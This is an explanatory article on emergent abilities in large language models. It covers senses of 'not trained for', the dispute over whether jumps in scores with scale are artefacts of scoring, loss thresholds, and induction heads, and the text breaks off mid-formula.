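# Emergent abilities in large language models: whether networks hold abilities they were not trained for, and what that implies for architecture design

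## What is an ability a model was not trained for?

A large language model is a computer program that continues text. Given the start of a passage, it assigns a probability to every possible next piece of text. Repeatedly choosing a piece and appending it produces a whole answer, essay or program. Developers train the model by having it predict enormous amounts of existing writing. The trained model can do things nobody wrote instructions for, such as translating, adding numbers or playing chess. People often say that the model "was not trained for" these tasks. Depending on how the phrase is read, it is true of almost everything a language model does or false of most of the famous examples.

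### How a language model learns

The pieces of text are called *tokens*. A token can be a common word, a fragment of a rarer one, a digit or a punctuation mark. OpenAI's GPT-2, described in *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners* (Radford, Wu and colleagues, 2019), has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. A model turns each token into a list of numbers, called a vector, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers.

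Almost all current models use *transformer* layers, a design from 2017 with two parts. The attention part moves information between tokens using several *attention heads*. At each position in the text, a head compares that position's vector with the vectors at earlier positions, gives each earlier position a weight, and retrieves a weighted mixture of their contents. In "Anna lost her keys because she", a head might carry information about "Anna" to the position of "she". The feed-forward part then transforms each position's vector separately. After the last layer, the model converts the final vector into probabilities for the next token.

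The *architecture* is this fixed plan of the layers, their connections and their operations. It does not set the *weights*, or parameters, which are the numbers that determine what each head responds to and what each feed-forward part computes. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) introduced GPT-3, an OpenAI model with 96 layers, 96 heads per layer and 175 billion weights.

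The weights start out random, and training adjusts them by a single criterion. A model gives a passage of tokens $s_1, \dots, s_n$ the probability

$$p(s_1,\dots,s_n)=\prod_{i=1}^{n} p(s_i \mid s_1,\dots,s_{i-1}),$$

and its *loss* is the average penalty per token:

$$L=-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log p(s_i \mid s_1,\dots,s_{i-1}).$$

The penalty is 0.69 if the model gave the actual next token a probability of 0.5, and 4.6 if it gave it a probability of 0.01. Training calculates how each weight affects the loss, shifts every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, and moves on to the next batch of text. GPT-3 was trained on 300 billion tokens this way.

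This stage is called *pretraining*, and it produces a *base model*. Developers now usually add *post-training*, in which they train the base model further on worked examples of good answers, or reward it for good results (reinforcement learning). The versions of GPT-2 and GPT-3 in the two papers are base models, so they are fairly good evidence of what training on text prediction alone produces.

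*Scale* covers the number of weights, the amount of training text and the amount of computation, which need not grow together. The models Chinchilla and Gopher took similar amounts of computation to train, but Chinchilla has a quarter as many weights (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022, *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*). Loss falls smoothly as scale grows, roughly along a power law. Brown and colleagues extended that law by two more orders of magnitude of computation and found only slight departures from it.

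A user gives a trained model a task through the *prompt*, the text the model continues. The prompt can contain only an instruction (zero-shot), an instruction and one worked example (one-shot), or as many examples as fit, typically 10 to 100 for GPT-3 (few-shot). When a model picks up a task from its prompt this way, without any change to its weights, researchers call it *in-context learning*.

### Three meanings of "not trained for"

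An *ability* is a kind of task that a model can do reliably on new inputs under stated conditions. Saying that a model was not trained for a task can mean that the training objective does not name the task (the objective sense), that the training data do not contain it (the data sense), or that the developers did not intend it (the intention sense).

The objective sense is the easiest to satisfy and the least informative. The next-token objective specifies no task other than prediction, so in this sense a base model is trained for nothing else. But learning to predict text can include training on a specific task. If a web page has an English sentence followed by its French translation, the penalty on the French tokens is the same as the penalty a translation system would receive for that pair. Radford and colleagues argued more generally that the objective for a specific task is the language-modelling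 objective restricted to part of the sequence, so a model that predicted the whole sequence as well as possible would also do the task as well as possible. They speculated that a large enough model would begin to infer and perform the tasks demonstrated in ordinary text, because doing so improves prediction. This was an early statement of the idea that a text predictor could learn to perform tasks in general. On this argument, the tasks are part of the training, although they aren't labelled as tasks.

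Whether GPT-2 was trained for **translation** depends on which sense is meant. Its developers did not intend it to learn French. Radford and colleagues had removed non-English pages from the training data, and the model's performance surprised them. But a language detector still found about 10 megabytes of French in the 40-gigabyte collection, some of it in English pages that quoted a French phrase and translated it. From French into English, the model scored 11.5 on BLEU, a measure from 0 to 100 of overlap with human translations, while the best system trained without paired sentences scored 33.5. From English into French it scored 5, which hardly counts as an ability, since replacing each word using an automatically built dictionary did slightly better.

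A year later, OpenAI intentionally let more languages into GPT-3's training text, and about 7% of the words were not in English. With examples in the prompt, the model scored 39.2 BLEU translating French into English. Brown and colleagues wrote that translation "clearly must be learned during pretraining". GPT-3 had no translation objective, but its training data included translation, and it is a stretch to call the ability unintended.

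**Three-digit addition** is a better example of the data sense, which covers two cases: the exact question is missing from the training data, or the whole kind of task is. With examples in the prompt, GPT-3 got 80.2% of three-digit sums right. Brown and colleagues searched the training text for their 2,000 test sums, written with either a plus sign or the word "plus", and found 17. Recall of those exact strings can therefore explain very little of the score. The wrong answers also suggest that the model was calculating rather than recalling, since it often failed to carry a 1.

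But the search covered only two formats. Sums also occur in tables, invoices and homework pages, so web text surely contains addition as a kind of task. The survey *Language Model Behavior* (2023) reports that accuracy in arithmetic correlates strongly with how often the numbers appear in text, which would be unexpected if a model had simply learned the rule. Brown and colleagues wrote the arithmetic tests to see what GPT-3 could do without task-specific training, and nothing suggests that anyone chose the training text with arithmetic in mind.

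The popular claim that models have abilities they were not trained for is most misleading for **chess**, because these models were trained on chess games. Players record games as lists of moves, such as "1.e4 e5 2.Nf3", and a language model can train on these lists like any other text. *The Chess Transformer* (2020) was an early attempt that used 2.19 million games and did not give the model the rules. *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models* (Karvonen, 2024) trained two small models, of 25 and 50 million weights, on 16 million games from the website Lichess. The larger one made legal moves 99.8% of the time and won 70% of 5,000 games against the chess program Stockfish at its weakest setting. In a sample of 100 games, every game differed from all those in the training data by the tenth turn, so the model was not replaying old games.

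This model's training objective was to predict the next character. The computer scientist Nicholas Carlini writes, in a blog post on a chess-playing language model, that such a model plays to make the game text likely, not to win. When Karvonen started games from boards scrambled by 20 random moves, the larger model's win rate fell from 70% to 17%. One explanation he offers is that random moves look like those of weak players, so the model predicts more weak moves. In the other two senses, though, this model was trained for chess and nothing else, because its data were all chess and Karvonen built it to see whether it would play.

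It is harder to tell whether a general-purpose model was trained to play chess. OpenAI's *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023) discloses that GPT-4's pretraining data included the move lists of chess games, but only from players rated 1800 or higher. This filter suggests that somebody cared about the quality of the chess. In his post *A Chess-GPT Linear Emergent World Representation*, Karvonen concludes that a related OpenAI model's chess "is not magic", because a few million games are enough to teach any such network to play. *Language Models that Play Chess and Explain Their Moves* (Bhaskar, Cheng and Chen, 2026) estimates ratings of 2071 for GPT-5.6-Sol and 2201 for Gemini-3.1-Pro, against 2730 for the median grandmaster in fast games on Lichess. Companies rarely publish their training data, so outsiders cannot tell how much chess these models were trained on or whether anyone wanted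 them to play well.

The training data therefore contains tasks of the same kind as all three. Tasks invented to test a model are more likely to be missing from it. Brown and colleagues inserted random punctuation and spaces between the letters of a word and asked GPT-3 to restore the word. GPT-3 succeeded 8% of the time with only an instruction and 67% of the time with 100 examples in the prompt. They thought the task was unlikely to occur in the training text but could not confirm this.

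### Two meanings of "emergent"

Writers often call untrained abilities "emergent", and that word has two senses of its own. The broad one comes from the study of complex systems. Bommasani, Hudson and colleagues (2021), in *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models*, a long report from Stanford University, defined emergence as behaviour that is "implicitly induced rather than explicitly constructed". Their main example was in-context learning in GPT-3, which, they wrote, nobody had specifically trained for or anticipated. (The second half is debatable. Radford and colleagues had already put examples in GPT-2's prompt to get translations, and Brown and colleagues set out to test whether in-context learning would grow with scale.)

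The Georgetown University research centre CSET uses the broad sense of "emergent" and concludes that every ability a network acquires is emergent, because people design only the network's simple structure and the training algorithm. That is correct, but it means the label doesn't distinguish any ability from another. The philosopher Havlík makes a stronger claim in *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025). He argues that networks are complex nonlinear systems whose abilities belong to the whole, as in physics or biology, and that nobody can derive them from the behaviour of single neurons. As part of his evidence, he notes that changing a single starting weight by one part in ten billion can alter a trained network as much as starting from entirely new random weights. This sensitivity makes it hopeless to predict the particular weights that a training run will reach, but it doesn't show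 that the abilities are equally unpredictable. The smooth fall of the loss with scale suggests that some properties of the whole are quite regular.

In the narrow sense, which Wei and colleagues made standard, an emergent ability is one that small models lack and larger ones have. CSET notes that their definition leaves out two things the paper relies on elsewhere, that the ability appears suddenly and that nobody could have predicted it from the smaller models. Three-digit addition is a stock example. The second-largest GPT-3 model, with 13 billion weights, got fewer than 10% of the sums right. Researchers dispute whether such jumps are real or come from the scoring. From here on, *emergent ability* has the narrow sense unless otherwise stated.

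The narrow sense is independent of all three senses of "not trained for". GPT-3 had no separate objective for translation or addition, yet its translation improved smoothly with model size across every language pair that Brown and colleagues tested. Presumably, an ability that developers train for directly can also appear late and abruptly.

### From ability to architecture

Untrained abilities interest people who design networks because they seem to reveal what a network contains, and so what its architecture is good for. The reasoning is rarely written out in full. Reconstructed, it runs:

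1. The model does task T.
2. Nobody trained it for T.
3. So what T requires is encoded in the weights.
4. Finding what is encoded, and where it stops, shows what the architecture supplies or lacks.
5. So such findings should guide the design of architectures.

Premise 1 fails if the score does not reflect an ability. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2025) lists the usual reasons: test questions leak into the training data, and rewording a question or changing the names in an arithmetic problem can shift results drastically. Leakage does not always invalidate a score. Brown and colleagues found 132 of the 273 items of one pronoun test in GPT-3's training text, in a different format, but the score fell by only 2.6% when they dropped the items their overlap check had flagged. A collapse in the score on fresh or reworded inputs would refute premise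 1.

Refuting premise 2 requires evidence that the model was trained for the ability, and what counts as evidence depends on the sense of "trained for". The GPT-4 move lists refute the premise in the data sense. No evidence could refute it in the objective sense for a base model, so in that sense it can give the argument little support. If the developers rewarded the model for doing T during post-training, that can refute the premise in all three senses.

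Premise 3 has a weak reading that is almost trivially true. A finished network's output depends on its architecture, its weights, the prompt and random sampling, so the weights must hold whatever the other three do not supply. The prompt may supply a lot, though. In the punctuation task, the examples raised success from 8% to 67%, and Brown and colleagues left open how far a model learns a task from its prompt and how far it recognises one it already knows. The strong reading is that the weights hold a general method for T. Evidence that they hold only a collection of special cases would refute it. *Algorithmic Phase Transitions in Language Models* (2024) looked for general rules of addition in Google's small model Gemma-2-2b, using sums of numbers with up to nine digits, and concluded that the model had not learned them. GPT-3's accuracy fell from 80% on three-digit sums to about 25% on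 four digits and under 10% on five, whereas the schoolbook method works at any length. This drop alone does not show that GPT-3 lacks a general method, since people adding in their heads also make more mistakes on longer numbers.

Careless uses of premise 4 already have a counterexample. GPT-3 scored at chance on Word in Context, a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. Brown and colleagues suspected that the cause might be an architecture that processes text only from left to right, and proposed a large model that processes it in both directions. Wei and colleagues report that Google's PaLM, which also processes text from left to right, scored clearly above chance once it reached 540 billion weights. Some limits lie outside the network. None of the GPT-3 models could spell a word backwards, and they received text as tokens that each cover a good part of a word, not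 as separate letters. To blame an architecture for a failure, one has to show that the failure persists with more scale, different data and different training, and that changing the architecture removes it.

Premise 5 could be false even if the other four were true, because designers might do just as well without such findings. This was largely the case for GPT-3. Brown and colleagues chose its layer dimensions for computing efficiency and an even load across processors, citing earlier evidence that the loss is not very sensitive to those choices. In a recent case on the other side, Bhaskar and colleagues drew on earlier research showing that a specialised chess network encodes the positions of the pieces, the legal moves and some tactical continuations. They therefore connected such a network to a small language model through added attention layers, instead of relying on the language model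 to learn chess from text. After seven rounds of further training, the combination reached an estimated rating of 2697, far above the two general models. However, the specialised network had been trained for chess and already played at a near-superhuman level. Knowledge of a trained ability therefore guided this design, whereas the argument depends on cases in which knowledge of an untrained ability does so.

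## Do abilities appear suddenly with scale, or does the scoring make it look so?

The case for sudden abilities rests on graphs that plot a model's score on a task against its size, measured in weights or training computation. On most tasks the score rises steadily with size, but on some it stays near chance through several sizes of model and then rises sharply. In 2022, Wei and colleagues collected such cases as examples of emergent abilities, which they thought nobody could predict by extrapolating from smaller models.

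As Quanta Magazine's *How Quickly Do Large Language Models Learn Unexpected Skills?* notes, no one disputes that large models can do tasks that small ones cannot. The disagreement is over whether something in the models changes abruptly with scale, or whether they improve steadily and the scoring makes the improvement look abrupt.

### The jumps of 2022

The main examples were eight tasks that models attempted after seeing one or more solved problems in the prompt. The models came from five families, which were OpenAI's GPT-3, Google's LaMDA and PaLM, and DeepMind's Gopher and Chinchilla. Four tasks came from BIG-Bench, a crowd-sourced collection of more than 200 tests. These were arithmetic with two- and three-digit numbers, transliteration from phonetic symbols, unscrambling words, and answering questions in Persian. The other four were a test of truthfulness, a test of directions in a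 small world drawn in text, the Word in Context test, and MMLU, a large set of multiple-choice exam questions in 57 subjects.

On the arithmetic tasks, GPT-3 models scored close to zero until they had 13 billion weights, and LaMDA models until they had 68 billion. On MMLU, models with about 10 billion weights or fewer did no better than guessing, while models with 70 to 280 billion did much better. These thresholds mark the size at which scores begin to rise, which can be well below the size at which a model does the task reliably. The GPT-3 model with 13 billion weights still got most three-digit sums wrong.

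The threshold also varies between models. On 14 BIG-Bench tasks, PaLM scored above chance with 62 billion weights, while LaMDA with 137 billion and GPT-3 with 175 billion stayed near chance. Wei and colleagues suggested better training data and differences in architecture as possible reasons, but testing each difference separately would have been too expensive.

They also applied the word "emergent" to techniques that help only large models. In chain-of-thought prompting, for instance, the model writes out intermediate steps before it answers. This worked better than answering directly only once models reached around 100 billion weights.

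"Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models" acknowledges that the scoring might be partly responsible for the sudden jumps. Many tests give credit only for an answer that matches the target exactly, so a model that improves from two correct digits to three in a longer answer gains nothing. On six BIG-Bench tasks, the paper also reports the loss on the correct answers, which fell as models grew, even among small models whose scores had not improved. The paper describes scoring as an incomplete explanation because jumps also occurred on classification tasks, where an answer can't be partly correct.

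### A harsh score on a steady improvement

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, turned that suspicion into a small mathematical model and three tests. Suppose that the loss per token on some task falls smoothly as the number of weights $N$ grows, following a power law:

$$\ell(N)=\left(\frac{N}{c}\right)^{\alpha},\qquad c>0,\quad \alpha<0.$$

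The probability that the model gives to the right token is then $p=e^{-\ell(N)}$, which rises smoothly towards 1. If an answer has $k$ tokens and the errors are independent of one another, then

$$P(\text{whole answer right})=p^{k},\qquad \text{expected wrong tokens}=k(1-p).$$

For an answer of ten tokens, this gives:

| Chance that each token is right | Loss per token | Chance that all ten are right | Expected wrong tokens |
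|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.69 | 0.001 | 5 |
| 0.8 | 0.22 | 0.11 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 0.11 | 0.35 | 1 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.90 | 0.1 |

Going from 0.5 to 0.8 removes three of the five expected errors but raises the share of perfect answers by only 11 percentage points. Going from 0.9 to 0.99 removes less than one error but raises the share by 55 points. A plot of only perfect answers therefore shows almost no change at first and then a sharp rise.

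Small tests make the leap look sharper. A model that gets each token right half the time produces about one perfect answer in a thousand, so on a test of 100 questions it will score exactly zero about nine times in ten. Widely spaced models have a similar effect. The four GPT-3 models that outsiders could query in early 2023 had 0.35, 1.3, 6.7 and 175 billion weights, and any steep rise within the last gap looks like a single step. (The independence assumption is false, as the three concede. If errors cluster in the same answers, more answers come out perfect than $p^k$ predicts. Their argument needs only the general shape.)

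Their first test used the GPT-3 family's answers to two-digit multiplications and four-digit additions. When they scored these for exact correctness, they got the familiar jump on results of four or five digits. When they scored the same answers by *token edit distance*, the number of tokens one would have to insert, delete or change to reach the right answer, the improvement was steady. With more test questions, they found that even the smallest model gave exactly right answers more often than chance. Accuracy also fell roughly geometrically as the results got longer, as $p^k$ predicts. This test is the best evidence in the paper because only the scoring changed, not the models or their outputs.

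For the second test, they surveyed BIG-Bench, reasoning that real jumps should appear under any reasonable metric. At most 5 of 39 metrics showed a possible jump. In Jason Wei's hand-annotated list of emergent abilities, only 4 metrics did, and two of those, exact match and a multiple-choice grade, accounted for more than 92% of the cases. The multiple-choice grade is 1 if the model puts the highest probability on the right option and 0 otherwise. The 92% figure is hard to interpret without knowing how often BIG-Bench uses these two metrics, since the most common metrics would show the most jumps anyway.

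Schaeffer and colleagues checked this more directly by taking tasks on which LaMDA jumped under the multiple-choice grade and rescoring them with the *Brier score*, the squared distance between the model's probabilities for the options and the right answer. The jumps disappeared. They also warned that some jumps may be flukes, because BIG-Bench offers so many combinations of task, metric and model family to search. They estimated about a million combinations, though their own figures (220 tasks, 40 metrics, 10 families) multiply to about 90,000.

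For the third test, the three tried to produce abrupt new abilities in image models, where researchers had not reported any. They trained small networks of different sizes to compress and reconstruct photographs, and the average error fell smoothly with size. When they instead counted the images with an error below a chosen cutoff, the count jumped. Transformers that classified handwritten characters also improved steadily when scored on each character, but their scores jumped when a point required every character in a sequence to be right. In AIhub's interview *Are emergent abilities of large language models a mirage?* (2024), Miranda likens this to an interventional experiment, in which one changes a single variable and watches the effect. The test establishes that a metric is enough to produce a jump, but it can't establish that metrics produced the jumps in language models.

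The paper claims only that some reported emergent abilities are mirages, and it explicitly leaves open that language models have genuine ones. Schaeffer went further in Stanford HAI's *AI's Ostensible Emergent Abilities Are a Mirage* (2023), saying of artificial general intelligence that "if it emerges, we should be able to see it coming". That would follow only if the smooth scores could predict the harsh ones.

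### Whole answers and wrong options

Jason Wei, first author of the 2022 paper, replies in *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities* that for many tasks the strict whole-answer score is the right one. Someone who asks for 15 + 23 wants 38. He grants that 37 may be closer than −2.591, but he sees little use in giving credit for it and thinks any rule for doing so would be arbitrary. Miranda points to school exams, where a pupil who forgets to carry a 1 still gets some of the marks, because one slip does not show that the pupil can't do arithmetic. Both are right, because the whole-answer score measures whether a model is useful as a calculator, while scoring individual digits gives better evidence of whether its weights hold anything relevant to addition.

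The Windows on Theory blog post *Emergent abilities and grokking* (2023) defends the harsh score without appealing to what users want. An athlete's jumping height grows smoothly with training, while the chance of clearing a one-metre hurdle rises sharply. The hurdle sets that threshold, and many real tasks have a similar one. In a long piece of reasoning, one wrong step can ruin everything after it. The power $k$ then comes from the task and would be there under any scoring. Often nobody can split such a task into steps before a model has solved it, so even an exact forecast of the loss might not be enough to predict which tasks the next model will solve.

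Wei accepts that a smooth substitute score would be very significant if it could predict the harsh one, but he had seen no substantial evidence that it could. Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024), a group that includes all three mirage researchers, later found a reason why this is difficult. In *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, they tracked individual multiple-choice questions across five model families and twelve benchmarks. The probability that a model assigns to the right answer rises quite regularly with training computation, but the score depends on how that probability compares with those of the wrong options, which also change.

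Suppose that three successively larger models give the right answer to a question probabilities of 0.02, 0.04 and 0.08, and give the only wrong option 0.03, 0.06 and 0.07. The right answer's probability doubles each time, while its share of the two options' combined probability is 0.40, 0.40 and 0.53. The models' grades on the question are 0, 0 and 1, because only the largest gives the right answer a higher probability than the wrong one.

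On ARC Challenge, a set of science questions, the log-probability of the right answer correlated strongly with training computation (above 0.75) for about 90% of questions. When Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues measured that answer's share of the probability given to all the available options, only 40% of questions showed such a strong correlation. The Brier score, which had removed the jumps in LaMDA's results in 2023, did not restore the correlation. A continuous score can be as hard to forecast as an all-or-nothing one, which weakens the mirage argument's claim that continuous scores make progress predictable.

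Some jumps also remain when the metric changes. Wei shows that the loss on the phonetic transliteration task has a large kink, and that several BIG-Bench metrics that give partial credit rise sharply at the same model size as exact match. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the internals of networks, concludes that the choice of metric explains only some of the reported cases. Its evidence includes abrupt changes within single training runs.

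It is harder to say how common such cases are. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found that performance improved smoothly and predictably on only 18 (39%). Of the other 28, some got worse with scale, some went up and down, and some were noisy or showed no trend, so they can't simply be counted as emergent. The pattern could also change with the experimental set-up. On one test of common sense, scores rose and fell in the first study but followed a clean trend in a second, which differed in details such as the number of answer choices. Work cited in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) found that under controlled conditions, accuracy often follows a simple power law in training computation. Irregular curves are common, but some of the irregularity probably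 comes from the experiments.

### A threshold in the loss

Perhaps model size was the wrong variable to plot scores against. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) used pretraining loss instead. They trained more than 30 models, ranging from 300 million to 32 billion weights, on the same mixture of English and Chinese text, with the same tokenizer and architecture, and tested them on 12 sets of questions. They trained three of the models, with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion weights, on 2.5 to 3 trillion tokens each and tested them at regular intervals. Models with the same loss got about the same scores, whatever their size and however much text they had trained on.

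On eight of the twelve sets, scores improved from the start as the loss fell. On the other four, they stayed at chance level until the loss fell to about 2.2, then began to climb. These four were MMLU, a similar set of Chinese exam questions called C-Eval, and the English and Chinese versions of a set of math word problems. Du and colleagues suspect that these four are simply harder.

To address the mirage objection, "Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective" rescored MMLU and C-Eval with two continuous metrics. The probability models gave the right option stayed flat until the same loss threshold. The Brier score improved earlier, but the paper argues that this early improvement is not progress on the task. Each question has four options, and each position is correct equally often. A model that always puts all its probability on option A gets an average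 Brier score of 1.5 (lower is better), and one that always gives each option 0.25 gets 0.75. Neither uses the question, so the fall from 1.5 to 0.75 shows only that the model has learned to spread its probability across the options. Real progress starts below 0.75, and the models reached that level only after their loss fell below the threshold.

The same reasoning weakens the LaMDA result from 2023. If the published Brier scores were averages over the options, which Du and colleagues think likely, then only the largest LaMDA model beat chance on the four tasks in the graph. The smooth line would mostly show models getting better at guessing. Havlík reads this reply as moving the dispute from whether a metric is continuous to how it compares with a relevant baseline, which seems the more useful question.

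A loss threshold also explains why thresholds in size appear and why they move. With a fixed amount of training text, loss falls with the number of weights roughly as

$$L(N)=L_\infty+\left(\frac{N_0}{N}\right)^{a},$$

where $L_\infty$ is the loss that no increase in size can remove, and $N_0$ and $a$ are constants. If an ability needs a loss below some value $\eta$, solving for $N$ gives the smallest model that will have it:

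$$N^{*}=N_0\,(\eta-L_\infty)^{-1/a}.$$

Training on more text lowers the loss at every model size, so a smaller model can reach a loss of $\eta$. Du and colleagues therefore redefine an emergent ability as one that models with higher pretraining loss lack and models with lower loss have.

Their evidence has gaps. They tried continuous metrics only on the two sets of exam questions. For the word problems they report exact match, so the $p^k$ objection applies fully there. The loss threshold of 2.2 is meaningful only for their training text and token vocabulary, because losses on different texts are not comparable. Scores also climb gradually past the threshold rather than leaping, though the bend after a flat stretch is enough to make a forecast from the weaker models wrong.

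The link between loss and ability may also hold across architectures. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) rely on other researchers' finding that models pretrained on the same data have equal abilities when their loss is equal, even if their architectures differ. If so, an architecture would affect abilities only through the loss it reaches.

### Emergence in complexity science

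Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell (2025), in *Large Language Models and Emergence*, think both sides are arguing about the wrong thing. In the study of complex systems, they write, a property is emergent when the parts of a system become organised so that a new and much shorter description predicts what the system does. For example, engineers can work out how water flows from its mass, pressure and other bulk quantities without following individual molecules. The bulk description *screens off* the molecules, meaning that knowing more about them would add nothing useful to the prediction. Emergence in this sense has little to do with surprise or sudden change.

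An abrupt change in performance is also not enough to show that an ability is emergent. A computer program may do nothing useful until the programmer adds the last loop, and then work perfectly, but nobody would call that emergence. Training might assemble an ability in a similar way, since it adjusts every weight to fit a huge amount of human text. Krakauer and colleagues therefore distinguish language models from crystals and fluids, whose order comes from many simple parts following simple rules. They also doubt the popular comparison with freezing water, because temperature is a single quantity, while "scale" combines billions of interdependent weights and a vast collection of text.

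They list five conditions, at least some of which should hold before anyone uses the word:

- Adding more components produces a new internal organisation with a simpler description.
- The system passes through a rapid change, such as a phase transition, into a new organisation that needs a new description.
- The system forms compressed internal representations and makes use of them.
- It finds a new internal "alphabet" for encoding regularities.
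- What it acquires on one task serves for others.

For a language model, they would require researchers to identify internal variables coarser than individual weights and activations, and to show that these variables explain or predict the behaviour without the finer detail. One of their candidates is a small transformer that learned from lists of moves in the board game Othello and formed an internal representation of the board, without any increase in scale. They consider the evidence incomplete even here, partly because it was unclear how much the network relied on the representation to choose its moves.

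This standard is demanding and a little vague. Meeting one of the five conditions may be enough, and the last seems testable from behaviour alone, yet Krakauer and colleagues insist that behaviour alone is never sufficient for a system that learns from complex data. Still, they are right that the shape of a score curve and the organisation of a network are separate matters. An ability could develop gradually and rest on a compact internal model, or appear suddenly without one.

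### Sudden arrival and encoded ability

Scores that rise smoothly with scale are evidence against an ability appearing suddenly, but not against its existence. If anything, they suggest that some of what the ability requires is in the weights at smaller scales than the harsh score indicates. When small GPT-3 models get four-digit sums exactly right more often than chance, their weights must already hold something that helps with addition.

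Curves of score against model size help to establish at what size a model can do a task, which is the first premise of the argument from abilities to architecture. They cannot establish whether its weights hold a general method, which is the strong reading of the third premise. A model might estimate the first digit of a sum from the size of the two numbers, work out the last digit from their last digits, and guess the ones in between. Its answers would have a fairly low edit distance from the correct sums but would rarely be entirely right. The edit distance would fall steadily as the model picked up more shortcuts like these, but it would also fall steadily if the model had one general method that slowly became more reliable. A jump in scores is no easier to interpret, since it could come from the completion of a general method or from the last shortcut needed to get a whole answer right.

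The claim that emergent abilities are hard to predict has held up better than the claim that they appear suddenly, which is a problem for anyone who designs networks. If two small trial models both score zero on a task, their scores don't show which design would do better at full size. A finer score might rank them, but only if it tracks later success, and a Brier score that is still worse than chance probably doesn't. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, recommends several checks before claiming emergence, which are using a continuous score where possible, comparing questions of similar difficulty, varying the prompts, removing the worked examples, and searching for internal measures that change before the visible jump. Only the last of these could show whether a network is developing a method or accumulating shortcuts, because it examines the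 network and not just its answers.

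## What changes inside a network when an ability appears?

The curves discussed so far compare finished models of different sizes. Researchers can also follow a single model through training. The developers of some open models release *checkpoints*, which are copies of the weights saved at intervals, so anyone can test each copy and inspect its attention heads. The best-studied case is a pair of heads that lets a transformer continue a repeated sequence.

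### Induction heads

Suppose that a text consists of the tokens A B C A B, and the model has to predict the next one. C is the natural guess, because C followed B last time. If the tokens are random, general knowledge of what tends to follow B is no help, and the model has to get the answer from the passage itself. A transformer can do this with two heads in different layers:

1. A *previous-token head* in an earlier layer works at every position. It fetches the identity of the token one place to the left and adds it to the vector there. The vector at C now holds both "C" and "preceded by B".
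2. An *induction head* in a later layer works at the last position, where the current token is B. It compares B with the marks that the previous-token head left, and gives most of its attention weight to the position marked "preceded by B".
3. The induction head copies the token it finds there, C, into the last position, which raises the probability that the model predicts C.

The procedure works for any tokens, including tokens in sequences that never occurred in training. It normally needs two layers, because one layer must write the marks before the induction head in a later layer can match against them.

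Olsson, Elhage and colleagues first linked these heads to a jump in ability in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022). They followed 34 transformers through training at Anthropic. They measured in-context learning as the drop in loss from the 50th token of a passage to the 500th, which is a broader measure than success with worked examples. In models of every size with more than one layer, this drop stayed below 0.15 at first, rose to about 0.4 between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion training tokens, and then remained there. Induction heads formed in the same window, and the loss curve, which otherwise flattened steadily, briefly steepened.

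The changes in individual predictions also fit this explanation. On the first paragraph of *Harry Potter*, the models got better at completing "Dursley" when the name recurred. They got worse at predicting "Potter" the first time "Mrs Potter" appeared, because "Dursley" had followed "Mrs" both times before.

Induction heads and in-context learning may appear together because models learn at that point to combine layers in general, which makes both induction heads and other mechanisms possible. To test this, Olsson and colleagues changed the architecture so that each head could match against a blend of a token and its predecessor, which makes the previous-token head unnecessary. One-layer models then acquired in-context learning, which they otherwise never did, and deeper models acquired it earlier. The team also removed heads from trained models. In small models without feed-forward layers,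 removing the induction heads eliminated almost all in-context learning.

The earlier evidence for large models was only correlational. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) extends the removal test to Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models. Without their induction heads, the models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion weights predicted artificial token sequences no better than chance, and the one with 3 billion did much worse than before. Removing the same number of other heads made little difference. But as *Understanding AI from the Inside* points out, removing a head from a finished model shows only that the model needs it at that checkpoint, not that the head's formation caused the ability to appear. The change of architecture is better evidence about the cause, because it changed when the heads could form.

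It is still doubtful that induction heads explain most in-context learning in large models. Some researchers have found that a different set of heads is mainly responsible when a model learns a task from worked examples.

### Why the change is abrupt

In *The emergence of sparse attention*, Zucchet, D'Angelo and colleagues (2025) use a small mathematical model to explain why an ability can appear suddenly after a long wait. Their network receives $T$ random vectors, each with $d$ numbers, and must learn which one to use and what fixed transformation to apply to it.

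At the start, its attention is spread evenly, so the relevant vector makes up only $1/T$ of what the network receives, and the transformation is hard to learn. The attention can't improve either, because looking at the right place brings no benefit until the transformation is partly right. Let $w$ be how much of the transformation the network has learned, and $g$ how far its attention score for the right position exceeds the others. Both begin at zero, and early in training they follow

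$$\frac{dw}{dt}=\frac{1+g}{\tau},\qquad \frac{dg}{dt}=\frac{w}{\tau},\qquad \tau=T\sqrt{d}.$$

Each quantity speeds up the other, so both grow very slowly at first and then exponentially. The time scale $\tau$ is proportional to the length of the input, so doubling the number of items the network must search roughly doubles the time this growth takes.

Small transformers behaved similarly on *associative recall*, the task of using a cue to retrieve the matching item from earlier in a sequence. Doubling the number of pairs to remember made the plateau almost five times as long. Repeating the relevant item within the sequence shortened the plateau by a factor of up to four, but with too much repetition the model learned shortcuts that failed on sequences without repeats.

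In natural text, the start of the change is surprisingly predictable. Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, found that induction heads begin to form after about

$$N_{\text{tokens}}\approx 574{,}000\times B^{0.63}\,C^{0.38}$$

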